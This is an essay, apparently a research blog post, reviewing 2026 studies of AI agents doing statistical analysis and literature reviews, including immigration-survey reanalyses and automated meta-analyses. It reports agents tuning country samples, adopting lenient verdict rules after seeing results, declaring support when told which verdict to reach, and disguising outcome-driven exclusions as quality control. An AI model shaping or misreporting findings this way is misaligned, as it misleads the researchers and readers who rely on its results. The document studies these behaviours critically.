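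This is mildly reassuring. By comparison, Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues, in *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias*, found significant bunching in papers submitted to a journal, before peer review could have caused it. Cunningham came to a favorable view of the Zurich agents, saying in an April 2026 post that Personal Learnings reproduces that they write cautiously and seem honest about what they find. The same post describes the 300 agents that searched for the answer they had been nudged towards.

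But a lack of bunching does not show that the samples were chosen fairly. The research-methods blog Data Colada gives an example in which p-hacking raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 30% without producing bunching. Bunching appears when the p-value moves in small steps and the analyst stops just after crossing the threshold, as might happen when someone drops outliers one at a time. Switching to another subgroup or set of years can move the p-value well past the threshold at once. Some of the most powerful changes to a sample would therefore be the hardest to detect by looking for bunching.

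Agents can also produce false findings when the user has no preference. Kucharski, in *The era of the statisticAIn?*, asked Claude Code whether there were any interesting patterns in a dataset of 100 people. Claude Code reported that better-educated people had fewer leisure activities each month (p = 0.019). The data were simulated noise, and the agent had run about 25 tests. If those tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value that low would be about 38%. Claude Code described the analysis as exploratory and withdrew the finding when Kucharski questioned it.

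Users can't count on noticing such errors. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues warn in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* that agents can reach falsely optimistic conclusions that are hard to detect. They propose making reasonable changes to the data or analysis to test whether the agent can reliably tell a real pattern from noise. Kucharski's agent would have failed such a test on its first answer, before he questioned it.

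## Choosing countries and survey waves: agents and the immigration data

In two experiments in the summer of 2026, research agents studied whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. They used surveys that 73 teams of human researchers had already analyzed to answer the same question. The surveys come from the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), which asks people in many countries whether the government should be responsible for providing jobs, health care and housing, supporting old people and the unemployed, and reducing income differences. The ISSP asked these questions in five rounds, called waves, in 1985, 1990, 1996, 2006 and 2016.

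The file that Miao and colleagues gave their agents has 152,594 respondents from 46 countries. But researchers measure immigration by country, so every respondent from Spain in 2006 has the same immigration value. The file contains only about 107 combinations of country and wave, so the choice of countries can matter much more than one would expect from the number of respondents.

Suppose an analyst compares two survey waves to test whether support for public housing fell most where immigration rose most. In four countries, the immigrant share of the population rose by 1, 2, 3 and 4 percentage points, and support changed by +1, 0, 0 and −1 points. The best-fitting line has a slope of −0.6, meaning that each extra point of immigration goes with 0.6 points less support. In a fifth country, the immigrant share rose by 10 points and support rose by 2. Adding that country changes the slope to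 +0.18. One analyst could leave it out because it is unusual, and another could keep it because its immigrant share rose the most.

An analyst can select one or more of five survey waves in 31 ways. With three candidate lists of countries, that makes 93 possible samples before any choice of method.

### What the human teams did

In 2014, David Brady and Ryan Finnigan tested the hypothesis with the 1996 and 2006 waves, using 13 rich democracies in some models and 17 countries in others, and found no general effect. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues had 73 teams test it independently. According to *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, the teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, and only 8 of 72 teams concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

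Borjas and Breznau (2026) reanalyzed these results in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* and, according to *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, found eight choices that linked a team's views on immigration to its estimates. Four concern the sample, namely whether to use all available countries and whether to include each of the 1996, 2006 and 2016 waves. Teams opposed to immigration tended to combine a narrower set of countries with a single survey question and the stock of immigrants (the share of residents born abroad). Teams in favor of immigration more often combined a broader set of countries with the flow of new arrivals, a scale built from several questions, or a more complex statistical model.

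The gap between human teams' estimates depends on how the teams are grouped. Miao and colleagues sorted 42 teams into two groups by how strongly they believed the hypothesis beforehand. The groups' average estimates differed by 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points of welfare support for each extra percentage point of immigrants. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* sorts teams by their answers about immigration policy and compares the 24 most opposed to immigration with the 24 in the middle. Their average estimates were −0.013 and −0.001 standard deviations, and two teams in each group declared support for the hypothesis. The two methods can group teams differently because a person can believe that immigration weakens support for welfare and still want more immigration. Neither comparison shows that a team's views caused its choices, because teams with different views may also differ in their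 training.

### Which countries the agents chose

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) each did the task 20 times. The agents were told about the earlier null result and asked to focus on advanced welfare-state democracies. Each agent first had to write a plan of up to 750 words that named the countries and waves and explained the choice of countries. It was not supposed to analyze any data until it finished the plan.

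Half of Claude Code's runs narrowed the sample to Brady and Finnigan's 13 countries in at least one model, compared with a quarter of 20 human teams drawn at random from the 73. The study concludes that agents, especially Claude Code, narrow the choice of countries. Counting models instead of runs gives a different picture:

| | Claude Code | Codex | 20 human teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs or teams with at least one model on the original 13 countries | 50% | 30% | 25% |
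| Share of all models that use the original 13 | 7% | 13% | 16% |
| Share of all models with three or more Eastern European countries | 9% | 4% | 28% |

The order reverses between the first two rows because Claude Code fitted about 53 models per run, while Codex fitted 18 and the human teams 16. An analyst who fits more models is more likely to try the 13-country list at least once. Even when counted by run, the difference between 10 in 20 and 5 in 20 could easily be chance (p is about 0.19). The bottom row is better evidence of narrowing. Hungary, Latvia, Slovenia, Poland, Croatia and Russia appear in some of the human teams' models but in none of the agents'. The instruction to focus on advanced welfare states may partly explain this. The figures for agents are approximate because software extracted the choices by matching text patterns in their code.

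Some of Claude Code's plans chose countries by a written rule. One version required a country to be a long-standing member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries; to be rated "Free" by Freedom House, which rates political liberties; and to appear in at least two ISSP waves. This is a decent inclusion criterion because another researcher could apply it without knowing how it affects the estimate, although "long-standing" still needs a date. In 90% of its plans, Claude Code also proposed repeating the analysis with each country left out in turn, which none of the 20 human plans mentioned. In the example with five countries, that check would have shown that the result depended on the fifth.

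When the prompt gave no preferred answer, the agents reached much the same conclusion as the human teams. Claude Code reported support for the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs and Codex in 3 of 20.

### A stated belief and an explicit instruction

The study then repeated the 20 runs with one sentence added at the start, which told the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and therefore favored tougher immigration laws. The average estimate barely moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents, which is, if anything, away from the stated belief. Support verdicts rose from 2 to 5 of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, changes that could be due to chance. But 20 runs are too few to rule out a moderate effect on verdicts, since 5 of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 49%.

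The belief may have changed which countries and survey waves the agents used. Claude Code included Italy, Austria and Portugal 35 to 38 percentage points more often, and Codex used the 1990 wave 25 points more often. None of these shifts is statistically distinguishable from chance. Human teams opposed to immigration tended to use fewer countries, the opposite of Claude Code's shift. A reader who checked the agents for the choices that biased people make would therefore probably have missed bias or found it where there was none.

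A third version of the prompt told the agents to explore defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis". Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2. The average share of its estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 19% to 26%, and the intervals around those figures overlap. Most of the change came when the agent drew a conclusion from its estimates.

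Codex's verdicts rose only from 3 to 5 of 20, but some of its largest changes were to the sample. It more often used the 1990 wave, added Austria, Italy and South Korea, and used a model that compares each country with itself over time. It also dropped a control for multicultural policies from many analyses. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* notes that the share of significantly positive estimates fell from 16% to 5%, and takes this as a sign that the instruction did not steer Codex's choices. I find that reading odd, because the hypothesis predicts a negative effect, so fewer positive estimates are a shift in the requested direction. With 20 runs, the shift could also be noise.

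The study attributes Claude Code's new verdicts mainly to missing decision rules. A decision rule specifies in advance which pattern of estimates would count as support, for example significantly negative effects on at least four of the six outcomes. Claude Code included such a rule in 11 of its 20 plans under the neutral prompt and in 8 of 20 under the instruction to find support. In at least 10 of the 12 runs that had this instruction but no rule, it declared support.

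But the study's counts suggest that missing rules explain little of the change. Of the 20 runs, 18 declared support, so at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule did, compared with none of the 11 runs with a rule under the neutral prompt. If runs with and without a rule had declared support at the same rates as under the neutral prompt, only about 3 of the 20 would have done so, even though three fewer had a rule.

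The change seems to have been in how the agent used its rules and wrote its conclusions. Fewer of its runs used the demanding rules that count significant outcomes. In one run, the agent said after the analysis that it was committing to a rule under which 16 of 18 estimates in the right direction counted as support. In another, it passed over a non-significant result on the combined scale, which it had planned as the main test, and counted individual estimates instead. Writing the plan before the analysis did not prevent this, because the agent already had the instruction when it wrote the plan.

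### Ten rounds with the results in view

Miao and colleagues reached a different conclusion about beliefs. Their main experiment used Claude Code with an older and smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Twenty agents received a paragraph describing a scientist who wanted much tougher immigration laws, and 20 received one describing a scientist who wanted them relaxed. Each paragraph also stated what the scientist thought the evidence showed. The researchers asked all 40 agents to analyze the data rigorously and asked none to reach a particular result.

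Each agent worked as follows:

1. It fitted ten models, which could differ in the outcome, the immigration measure, the method, the sample, the time period, the way it built variables, and the controls.
2. It reviewed the results, said what it would change and why, and fitted ten more.
3. It repeated this until it had completed ten rounds, with all earlier results available throughout.
4. It chose one of the 100 models as its main finding.

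Agents with the anti-immigration persona tended to report negative effects, while those with the pro-immigration persona tended to report positive ones. The average gap was 0.020, or 72% of the 0.028 gap between the human groups. But measured by the strength of the statistical evidence, the gap between the two sets of agents was nearly nine times the human one, so the smaller average gap does not mean that the agents were less biased than people. These comparisons include only the analyses that passed the AI review.

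The researchers also shuffled the immigration figures among the 107 combinations of country and wave, so that any link with welfare attitudes was due to chance. The personas still produced a gap of 0.008, about 40% of the gap in the real data. The gap in the shuffled data must have come from the agents' choices.

The two groups' estimates were nearly identical in the first round, but the gap grew over the next nine rounds and widened again when each agent picked its final model. The agents' notes suggest how this happened. Two agents with opposite personas got nearly the same negative estimates from simple regressions. The anti-immigration agent recorded them as showing less support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent suspected that other differences between countries explained them, and decided to compare each country with itself over time. That worry was sensible, and an even-handed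 analyst would have shared it, but only the agent that disliked the result acted on it.

The change it made was not a good way to get a positive result. Miao and colleagues pooled 4,392 models from these agents and a neutral group, and found that models comparing countries with themselves were somewhat less likely to give a positive estimate. An agent can reach a favorable result without knowing which choice will help, by revising its analysis until the result is favorable and then becoming less critical.

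Across the pooled models, 71% of the estimates were negative. The researchers trained a classifier to predict the sign of each estimate from a description of the analysis. The list of countries was among the most useful predictors, along with the outcome, the immigration measure, the controls and the method. Given one positive and one negative estimate, the classifier could tell which was which about 92% of the time. This figure may be too high, because the researchers split the training and test data by individual model rather than by run. An agent often fits several similar models in a run, so the classifier could have trained on models similar to the ones it was tested on.

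*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* found much less predictability. Fifteen yes-or-no choices, including whether a model used the original 13 countries, explained 0.2% of the variation in Claude Code's estimates, 16% in Codex's and 4% in the human teams'. The two analyses measure different things. A classifier given the whole list of countries can detect the effect of a single unusual country, which a yes-or-no label for the 13-country sample would miss, and it has to predict only the sign of an estimate, not its size. The evidence that the country list affects the sign is therefore fairly good, but I would not estimate how much of the overall variation it causes.

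### Why the studies disagree about beliefs

Model choice is one likely reason. Gunsilius and colleagues found the persona bias in an older model but not in two newer ones, and the newer generation in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* fits this pattern. However, Miao and colleagues found similar gaps using Codex with GPT-5.4, so the bias was not limited to Claude.

The procedure probably matters as well. Miao and colleagues' agents showed almost no bias in their first ten models, before they had earlier estimates to react to. The agents that wrote a plan first were in a similar position when they chose their countries and waves. They were also told not to tune their results, whereas Miao and colleagues told their agents to keep varying the analysis and pointed out that different controls could change the sign of the estimate. Miao and colleagues also reminded each agent of its perspective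 at the start of each new round.

The studies also averaged different estimates. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* takes the mean of all the estimates in a run, so if an agent fitted 50 models and emphasized its favorite, that emphasis would hardly affect the mean. Miao and colleagues measured the one model each agent put forward. But selection of a final model cannot explain the whole disagreement, because Miao and colleagues' two groups had already diverged by the tenth round, when the comparison still used the average of all ten models.

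Finally, Miao and colleagues compared two opposite beliefs, while the other study compared one belief with none. If the two beliefs shift the results by equal amounts in opposite directions, the other study would find only half the gap.

Neither study changed these features one at a time. A useful experiment would give the same model the same persona twice, once with a plan that fixes the countries and waves at the start and once with ten rounds of revision. Newer models showed little effect of a belief stated once, in a task that required a plan. Until someone runs the experiment, that result is weak grounds for letting an agent revise its sample after seeing estimates.

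### Other data, stronger pressure

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, tested agents on three other questions: whether soccer referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, whether AI help makes programmers slower, and whether people who watch more national television news have policy views that better match their stated ideology. The programming data came from a randomized trial by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. The television data came from the American National Election Studies, a long-running series of surveys of US voters.

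The researchers ran four models, all from 2025, under five prompts. One prompt was neutral, one expressed doubt about the hypothesis, and one expressed an expectation that it was true. The fourth told agents to search exhaustively for supportive evidence within accepted practice, and the fifth added that they had to maximize that evidence however they could. Every agent had to estimate a quantity the researchers had defined in advance. An AI auditor then read the whole record of each run and passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs.

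Among the runs that passed, the share declaring support differed between the doubting prompt and the most demanding one by 34 percentage points for the election data and 66 for the programming data. These large differences reflect obedience more than the effect of a belief, because they compare a skeptic with an agent ordered to find support. They also show that agents have wide latitude in defining the quantity to estimate. In the programming data, agents under the most demanding prompt removed outliers much more often. Their instructions were to present data processing as standard quality control and to justify exclusions by citing data quality.

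The auditor rejected 57% of runs under the most demanding prompt and 23% under the neutral one. The rejected runs that were told to seek support contained more sample restrictions that altered the effect and more searches for a favorable specification. So the auditor caught some outcome-dependent exclusions. It did better than Miao and colleagues' reviewers could with a summary of the final analysis, because it had the full record, including code and outputs. But the auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analyst models, and it may have been less likely to reject analyses that resembled its own.

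Bertran and colleagues report that the prompts seeking support produced lower p-values in the soccer and programming data. They do not report this shift for the election data, where support still differed by 34 points. Some of that difference may therefore have come from the agents' verdicts, as it did with Claude Code and the immigration surveys.

### What a fixed list of countries and waves would settle

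If a researcher had fixed the countries and waves for the immigration question before any agent started, the agents could not have switched between the 13-country list and a broader one, and Codex could not have added Austria, Italy, South Korea or the 1990 wave. Among the human teams, a fixed list would have removed four of the eight choices associated with the teams' views on immigration. It would also have removed one of the best predictors of an estimate's sign.

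It is unclear how much fixing the countries and survey waves would have reduced the persona gap. When Miao and colleagues made every agent use a combined welfare score as the outcome and the stock of immigrants as the measure, the personas still produced a similar gap. This does not show that the sample was responsible, because the agents could still choose controls and methods as well as countries and waves. Neither study included a test that fixed countries and waves and left everything else open, which would measure the benefit directly.

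An agent with a fixed list of countries could still influence its result substantially by switching between measures of immigration. After adjusting for other choices, models that used the stock of immigrants had about a ninth of the odds of a positive estimate, while models that used the flow had about five times the odds.

A fixed list of countries does not completely determine the analytic sample. All the agents' models in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* dropped respondents with missing values. If a country on the list has no figure for social spending in 1996, adding it as a control removes that country's 1996 respondents. Small undocumented decisions about how to code survey answers can also change who remains. The criteria therefore need a rule for missing data, and the report should list the countries and waves remaining in each model.

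Someone who already knows the results can also choose a fixed list. Brady and Finnigan's 13 countries were already known to give a null result in the 1996 and 2006 waves. A researcher hoping for another null could choose that list before starting the agent, and the agent would apply it. To guard against this, the researcher needs a reason for the list that would still hold if the earlier study had found a large effect.

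The rule for turning estimates into a verdict needs separate treatment, because Claude Code changed its verdicts with little change in its estimates. Human researchers also have some freedom in how they draw conclusions from their results. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* reports that the share of supportive results explained only about a third of the variation in the 73 human teams' conclusions.

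Suppose an agent has one estimate for each of the six ISSP questions and immigration has no effect. An estimate then has a 50% chance of being negative and a 2.5% chance of being significantly negative. The chance of a false verdict of support depends heavily on the rule:

| Rule for declaring support | If the six estimates are independent | If they always move together |
|---|---|---|
| At least four of six significantly negative | about 1 in 180,000 | 2.5% |
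| At least one of six significantly negative | 14% | 2.5% |
| At least four of six negative, significant or not | 34% | 50% |

The real figures would lie somewhere between the two columns, because the same people answered all six questions. Counting directions while ignoring significance makes a false verdict likely in either case, and Claude Code did something similar when it counted 16 of 18 estimates. But the strictest rule could easily miss a real effect on two or three of the policies.

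When instructed to find support, Codex more often used another loose rule, which counted the hypothesis as supported if the result for either the stock or the flow of immigrants was significantly negative. Such a rule appeared in the plan or the conclusion of 5 of 20 runs, up from 1. It gives the hypothesis two chances to pass without lowering the threshold for either test.

A researcher could avoid most of this by naming one outcome, one immigration measure and one main model along with the countries and waves, and stating that only a negative estimate with a 95% interval excluding zero counts as support. The agent could still run and report other analyses, but they would not change the verdict. The researcher should write this rule, because Claude Code's own rules gave little protection once it was told which verdict to reach.

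## Choosing studies: agents that review literature

A literature review often pools fewer than ten studies, so leaving out a single one can decide the result, as leaving out a single country can in the immigration data.

Suppose four studies estimate how much a reading course improves test scores. The effects are 0.30, 0.20, 0.00 and −0.20 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.10 each. Because the studies are equally precise, the pooled effect is the simple average, 0.075. Its standard error is 0.10/√4, or 0.05, and the p-value is about 0.13. The fourth study is a working paper that no journal has published. If the review excludes it as "not peer reviewed", the pooled effect rises to 0.167 and the p-value falls to about 0.004.

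| Study left out | Pooled effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.075 | 0.13 |
| 0.30 | 0.000 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.033 | 0.56 |
| 0.00 | 0.100 | 0.08 |
| −0.20 | 0.167 | 0.004 |

Many reviews include only peer-reviewed studies. Others also look for unpublished work, because journals tend to prefer significant results. A reviewer can defend either policy, even after seeing this table.

The calculation assumes that all four studies estimate the same true effect, which is doubtful when their estimates range from −0.20 to 0.30. A random-effects model lets the true effect vary between studies and widens the standard error accordingly. It gives the same averages here, but p is about 0.50 with all four studies and 0.06 with three. This model is more cautious, but dropping the working paper still lowers p because it raises the average and makes the remaining studies look more consistent. That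 apparent consistency reduces the standard error from 0.111 to 0.088, even though there is less data.

### Eight studies out of 28

*AUTOSYNTHESIS* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of agents that turns a question into a finished meta-analysis. A planning agent writes the eligibility criteria, other agents search for papers, read them and extract numbers, and fixed code pools the results. In July 2026, the researchers asked the system whether messages written by language models persuade people better than human-written messages or other controls. They compared its answer with a 2025 review by human experts, two of whom also worked on AutoSynthesis.

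| Stage | Papers left | Why papers dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Search of five open sources | 28 | – |
| Screening of titles and abstracts | 25 | Simple text rules marked them as off topic |
| Eligibility check on the full text | 19 | They failed a criterion, or the system could not get the full text |
| Pooling | 8 | The system could not get usable numbers |

One of the eight studies should have been excluded because it measured whether people preferred messages written by a language model, and people can like a message that doesn't change their minds. The expert review's lead author judged the study not directly relevant. Taherinezhad and colleagues count its inclusion as an eligibility error and suspect that the article's emphasis on persuasion misled the agent.

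The instructions made this kind of error likely. The planning agent had to write broad, permissive criteria, and the eligibility agent could reject a paper for its topic only if it was completely unrelated to the question. In doubtful cases, the eligibility agent was to include the paper and let later stages check it. A study of preferences for AI-written messages is related enough to persuasion to pass that test. A later filter was supposed to remove outcomes that did not answer the question, but it did not remove this one. A criterion that named the acceptable outcomes, such as a change in attitude or behavior after reading the message, would have given both stages something definite to check.

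The system also applied two exclusion criteria that nobody had chosen for scientific reasons. A paper's full text had to be available for automatic download, and the software had to be able to extract enough numbers from it. AutoSynthesis lacked two studies that the expert review included, one because it never came up in the search and the other because the system could not get the PDF. The need for extractable numbers had a larger effect, removing 11 of the 19 papers that had passed the eligibility check. The written criteria required quantitative results, but a paper can report them and still be excluded because they are in a figure or an appendix. Human reviewers face the same obstacles, as Taherinezhad and colleagues point out, but they can sometimes use a library subscription or write to the study's authors.

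These exclusions would do little harm if the missing studies resembled the others. But researchers who find no effect sometimes report only that there was "no significant difference". If the third study in the four-study example did that, the software would have no number to extract, and the pooled effect would rise from 0.075 to 0.100. The log would accurately list the reason for exclusion as insufficient data.

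AutoSynthesis found five of the seven studies in the expert review (71%). Taherinezhad and colleagues also give a corrected figure of six out of seven, which does not count one of the two misses against the software. This may be fair, but the pooled estimate still lacks the missed study's data.

AutoSynthesis may also have counted one study twice. Its list contains two papers by Bai with nearly the same title, and both report three experiments on the same policy topics with the same versions of GPT. They could be a preprint and its published version. AutoSynthesis removes duplicates by comparing titles, so it would miss a paper whose title had changed. If these are the same experiments, 3 of the 20 pooled effect sizes are repeats.

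### Does 0.143 agree with 0.020?

AutoSynthesis found that language models were significantly more persuasive than people, with a pooled effect of 0.143 standard deviations (95% interval 0.059 to 0.226). The expert review found no clear difference, with a pooled effect of 0.020 (95% interval −0.048 to 0.093). Taherinezhad and colleagues nevertheless consider the two conclusions broadly similar, because the gap of 0.123 is within a tolerance of 0.20 that earlier work used to compare reanalyses.

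That tolerance is too wide for this question. The experts' estimate was 0.020, so any estimate from −0.18 to 0.22 counts as agreement. An estimate at either end would be highly significant if it were as precise as AutoSynthesis's, so findings that people are clearly more persuasive and that language models are clearly more persuasive could both count as agreeing with the same review. The four-study example would also pass, because excluding the working paper moved the estimate by only 0.092.

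The two intervals overlap only between 0.059 and 0.093, and neither contains the other's estimate. If the estimates were independent, a gap this large would have a p-value of about 0.03. They are not independent because they share five studies, but that should bring them closer together. Some of the gap may have a good explanation, since AutoSynthesis included one study that appeared after the experts' search and another from a website they did not search. AutoSynthesis's estimate could even be the better one. But a reader would draw different conclusions from the two reviews, and a useful tolerance would be smaller than the smallest effect that matters for the decision.

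AutoSynthesis also recalculated its result with each study left out in turn, and the estimate stayed between about 0.13 and 0.16. This check cannot detect studies that never reached the pool, or the effect of removing several at once. The system's own breakdown by topic shows how much a narrower question would have mattered:

| Studies included | Effect sizes | Pooled effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
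| All | 20 | 0.143 | 0.059 to 0.226 |
| Published only | 19 | 0.133 | 0.048 to 0.219 |
| Health messages | 8 | −0.018 | −0.153 to 0.116 |
| Political messages | 7 | 0.182 | 0.128 to 0.236 |
| General persuasion | 5 | 0.331 | 0.243 to 0.418 |

Excluding unpublished work, which determined the result in the four-study example, would have changed little here. Restricting the review to health messages would have removed the effect, and restricting it to general persuasion would have more than doubled it. Both are reasonable subjects for a review. A full run took about half an hour and cost about $1.50. Users can edit the protocol, so they could try 20 versions of the criteria for about $30.

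### How early finds steer a search

AutoSynthesis writes its plan before it searches. Deep research agents, which search over several rounds and then write a cited report, choose each new query based on what they have already read. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) treats the documents such an agent opens as a selected sample. If the first document supports a claim, the agent may search for similar ones, open more supporting results and stop before it finds any counterevidence. Its report can then be one-sided even if every citation is accurate.

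They tested this with Open Deep Research, a public agent, on 36 debatable claims, each with a fixed set of documents for and against. Paired runs had the same documents and first query but differed in whether supporting or opposing documents ranked first. By the fourth search, the two runs were using different queries in 64% of pairs and had opened a different sequence of documents in 75%.

To measure how far such a sample is from the whole, Xiao and colleagues fix a candidate pool of *N* documents before the search begins. Each document *i* has a score *Y*ᵢ between −1 (against the claim) and 1 (for it). The target is the mean over the whole pool:

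θ* = (1/*N*) Σ *Y*ᵢ

The simplest estimate of θ* is the mean score of the documents the agent opened, which is wrong if the agent favored one side. Their correction works as follows:

1. Before the search, a statistical model predicts a score for every document in the pool. The mean of these predictions is *m̄*.
2. At each round *t*, the system logs *p*ₜ, the probability of choosing the document that the agent opened, and *s*ₜ, the probability that the search would last until that round.
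3. For each opened document, subtract the predicted score *m*ₜ from the real score *Y*ₜ, then divide by *Np*ₜ*s*ₜ. A document that the agent was unlikely to open gets more weight, because it stands in for similar ones that the agent missed.
4. Add up these results, divide by the maximum number of rounds *K*, and add the answer to *m̄*.

In symbols:

estimate = *m̄* + (1/*K*) Σ (*Y*ₜ − *m*ₜ) / (*Np*ₜ*s*ₜ)

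Suppose a pool has five supporting documents that score 1 and five opposing documents that score −1, so the target is 0. An agent opens one document, choosing each supporting document with probability 0.16 and each opposing one with probability 0.04. It opens a supporting document 80% of the time, so its average score over many runs is 0.6. If the predictions are all 0, the corrected estimate is 1/(10 × 0.16) = 0.625 after a supporting document and −1/(10 × 0.04) = −2.5 after an opposing one. Over many runs, these estimates average 0.8 × 0.625 − 0.2 × 2.5 = 0, which is the target.

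But −2.5 is impossible on a scale that stops at −1. With so few documents, the correction is right on average but can be far off in any one run. Xiao and colleagues therefore cut estimates off at the ends of the scale and, for the public agent, moved them halfway back to the mean prediction. In this example, that would give 0.31 or −0.50, with an average of 0.15. This brings back some of the bias but makes the estimates much steadier.

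### How well the correction worked

After the public agent had opened two documents, the corrected estimate had an average error of 0.229, which was 60.1% lower than the simple mean's 0.573. Reversing the document ranking also changed the corrected estimate 87.2% less than it changed the simple mean.

Most of that improvement came from the predictions. The mean prediction for the pool, calculated without opening any documents, had an error of 0.240 and no sensitivity to order. The correction was more useful on 200 questions from medical reviews, where the predictions alone did worse than the simple mean. There it reduced error by 9.2% and sensitivity to order by 39.4%. In another test, with up to ten rounds of search, the correction had a higher error than a simpler method that moved the mean of the opened documents toward the average answer to other questions.

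The correction requires a fixed pool of documents and logged selection probabilities. Nobody can list every document an agent might have opened on the open web, let alone give the probability of each, so Xiao and colleagues replaced the agent's search tool with their own. Every document in the pool must also have some chance of selection. If a quarter of the pool is behind paywalls and the accessible part has a mean of 0.2, the method can only place the mean for the whole pool between −0.10 and 0.40.

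Someone can also choose a pool of studies because of its results, just as they can with a fixed list of countries. The correction will then recover the mean of a biased pool.

The corrected estimates also can't show how much an agent's choices skewed its reading, because a good correction gives the same answer for both rankings. To measure the skew directly, Xiao and colleagues ran 4,800 further searches. Either the agent or a random draw picked the documents, and the search either stopped when the agent chose or ran for ten rounds. The effect of letting the agent pick documents was fairly consistent when they repeated a question. The effect of letting it decide when to stop was inconsistent, so there is only weak evidence that stopping skews the result predictably.

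### Do language models apply the criteria?

An agent with an unbiased pool and clear criteria can still choose the wrong studies. *MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems could reproduce the study lists of 86 published meta-analyses. The systems searched 140,585 article records, including the studies the original reviewers had chosen and many similar ones. The best search method put 91.7% of the chosen studies in its top 200 results. Three language models then read the titles and abstracts of those results, along with the written criteria, but their reports listed only 48% to 51% of the chosen studies.

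Better searching would not have closed this gap. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 only the studies that the original reviewers had chosen, it still listed just 48% of them. This may be partly because the models tend to write short lists, which averaged 10 to 13 articles per review when there were about 20 to find. But another system that judged each article separately accepted only 49% of the reviewers' chosen studies that it had retrieved, so short lists are not the whole explanation.

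The written criteria made little difference. Leaving them out changed the share of chosen studies that GPT-5.4 listed in a single pass by only one percentage point. An agent that ran repeated searches stated the criteria more accurately in its report when it had them, but its list of studies did not clearly improve. A report that states the right criteria is therefore poor evidence that the agent applied them. A simple date rule applied by code helped more. Removing articles published after the original review's search year raised the share of chosen studies in the top 20 results from 53.5% to 66.4%.

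Some disagreements in this test are not the model's mistakes. The original reviewers could sometimes read full texts when the models had only abstracts, and the answer key covers only the studies that Xie and colleagues could match to a PubMed record.

Screening in software engineering is no better. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) reports results for nine models on 34,528 papers from 24 reviews. The models wrongly excluded between 34% and 58% of the relevant papers. Losses varied more between reviews, from 18% to 85%. The two newest models lost about half of the relevant papers, roughly the same as the older ones.

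Huotala and colleagues then tested whether better criteria would help. They took seven reviews that had given the models trouble and rewrote the criteria as follows:

- They spelled out abbreviations and split compound rules.
- They turned negative rules into positive ones.
- They added definitions of vague terms from the original reviews.
- They removed rules that a title and abstract cannot settle, such as the year of publication.

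Eight recent models screened 448 papers with the new criteria. They missed slightly fewer relevant papers, and the decisions were easier for some models, but the overall improvement was modest.

This result is disappointing for anyone who hopes clear wording will make screening accurate. It is weaker evidence about the value of fixing criteria in advance, because fixed criteria also prevent an agent from switching to more convenient ones, an effect Huotala and colleagues did not test.

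They also had the models judge each criterion separately and let code combine the answers, which reduced performance only slightly. A reader can then see which criterion excluded a paper. But one wrong answer can exclude an eligible paper. If a model judges each of five criteria correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, an eligible paper passes all five about 77% of the time. With ten criteria, it passes about 60% of the time. Splitting a long criterion into several short ones therefore helps only if the short ones are much easier to judge.

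The choice of model can also change which studies a review includes. Hida, Ribeiro and Yahata (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran 12 models five times each on 518 papers from two reviews, using the same prompt template. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 83% on one review and from 37% to 84% on the other. Claude 3 Haiku tied for last on the first review but scored 81% on the second. Some models also answered the same question differently between runs, even at the setting meant to minimize randomness. These models are now old, so the exact figures matter less than the spread.

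In that experiment, each model rated its agreement with two criteria from 1 to 7, and a paper was included if both ratings were at least 5. Raising the cut-off to 6 would have made the rule stricter without changing the criteria. The plan for a review therefore has to specify the model, the prompt and the cut-off as well as the criteria.

### Errors and convenient omissions

No one asked the models in the screening studies to reach a particular conclusion, so the papers they missed are errors. An error can remove the same study that an agent would drop to reach a target, but the effects differ over many reviews. In the four-study example, an agent that loses one study at random gets 0.000, 0.033, 0.100 or 0.167, each equally often. These average 0.075, the same as the result from all four studies. An agent that always drops the least favorable study gets 0.167 every time.

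Unintentional errors can be systematic, since an agent that depends on free PDFs will keep missing the same kinds of study. Deliberate omissions are also harder to notice when models routinely miss half the relevant papers. Because results vary between runs, a user could repeat a review until it left out an inconvenient study.

Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026), in *Writing literature reviews with AI*, address narrowing more directly. They had a language model write reviews about changes in food systems, using different selections from the same 280 papers. With the same model and prompt, the review was mainstream and politically neutral when the model chose the papers, but critical and attentive to power when the researchers chose them. Nobody had asked for either slant, and the two selections overlapped by only 20%. They also observed that commercial models push a review further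 in whatever direction they infer the user wants.

This qualitative comparison shows how strongly the choice of papers can shape a review, though only on one topic. None of the six studies in this section gave an agent a target effect and recorded which studies it then excluded, so they contain no direct evidence that agents exclude studies to reach a target. Reviewing agents could well do so, but that is an inference from other kinds of data, such as survey data, which Miao and colleagues' agents reanalyzed until the results suited an assigned belief.

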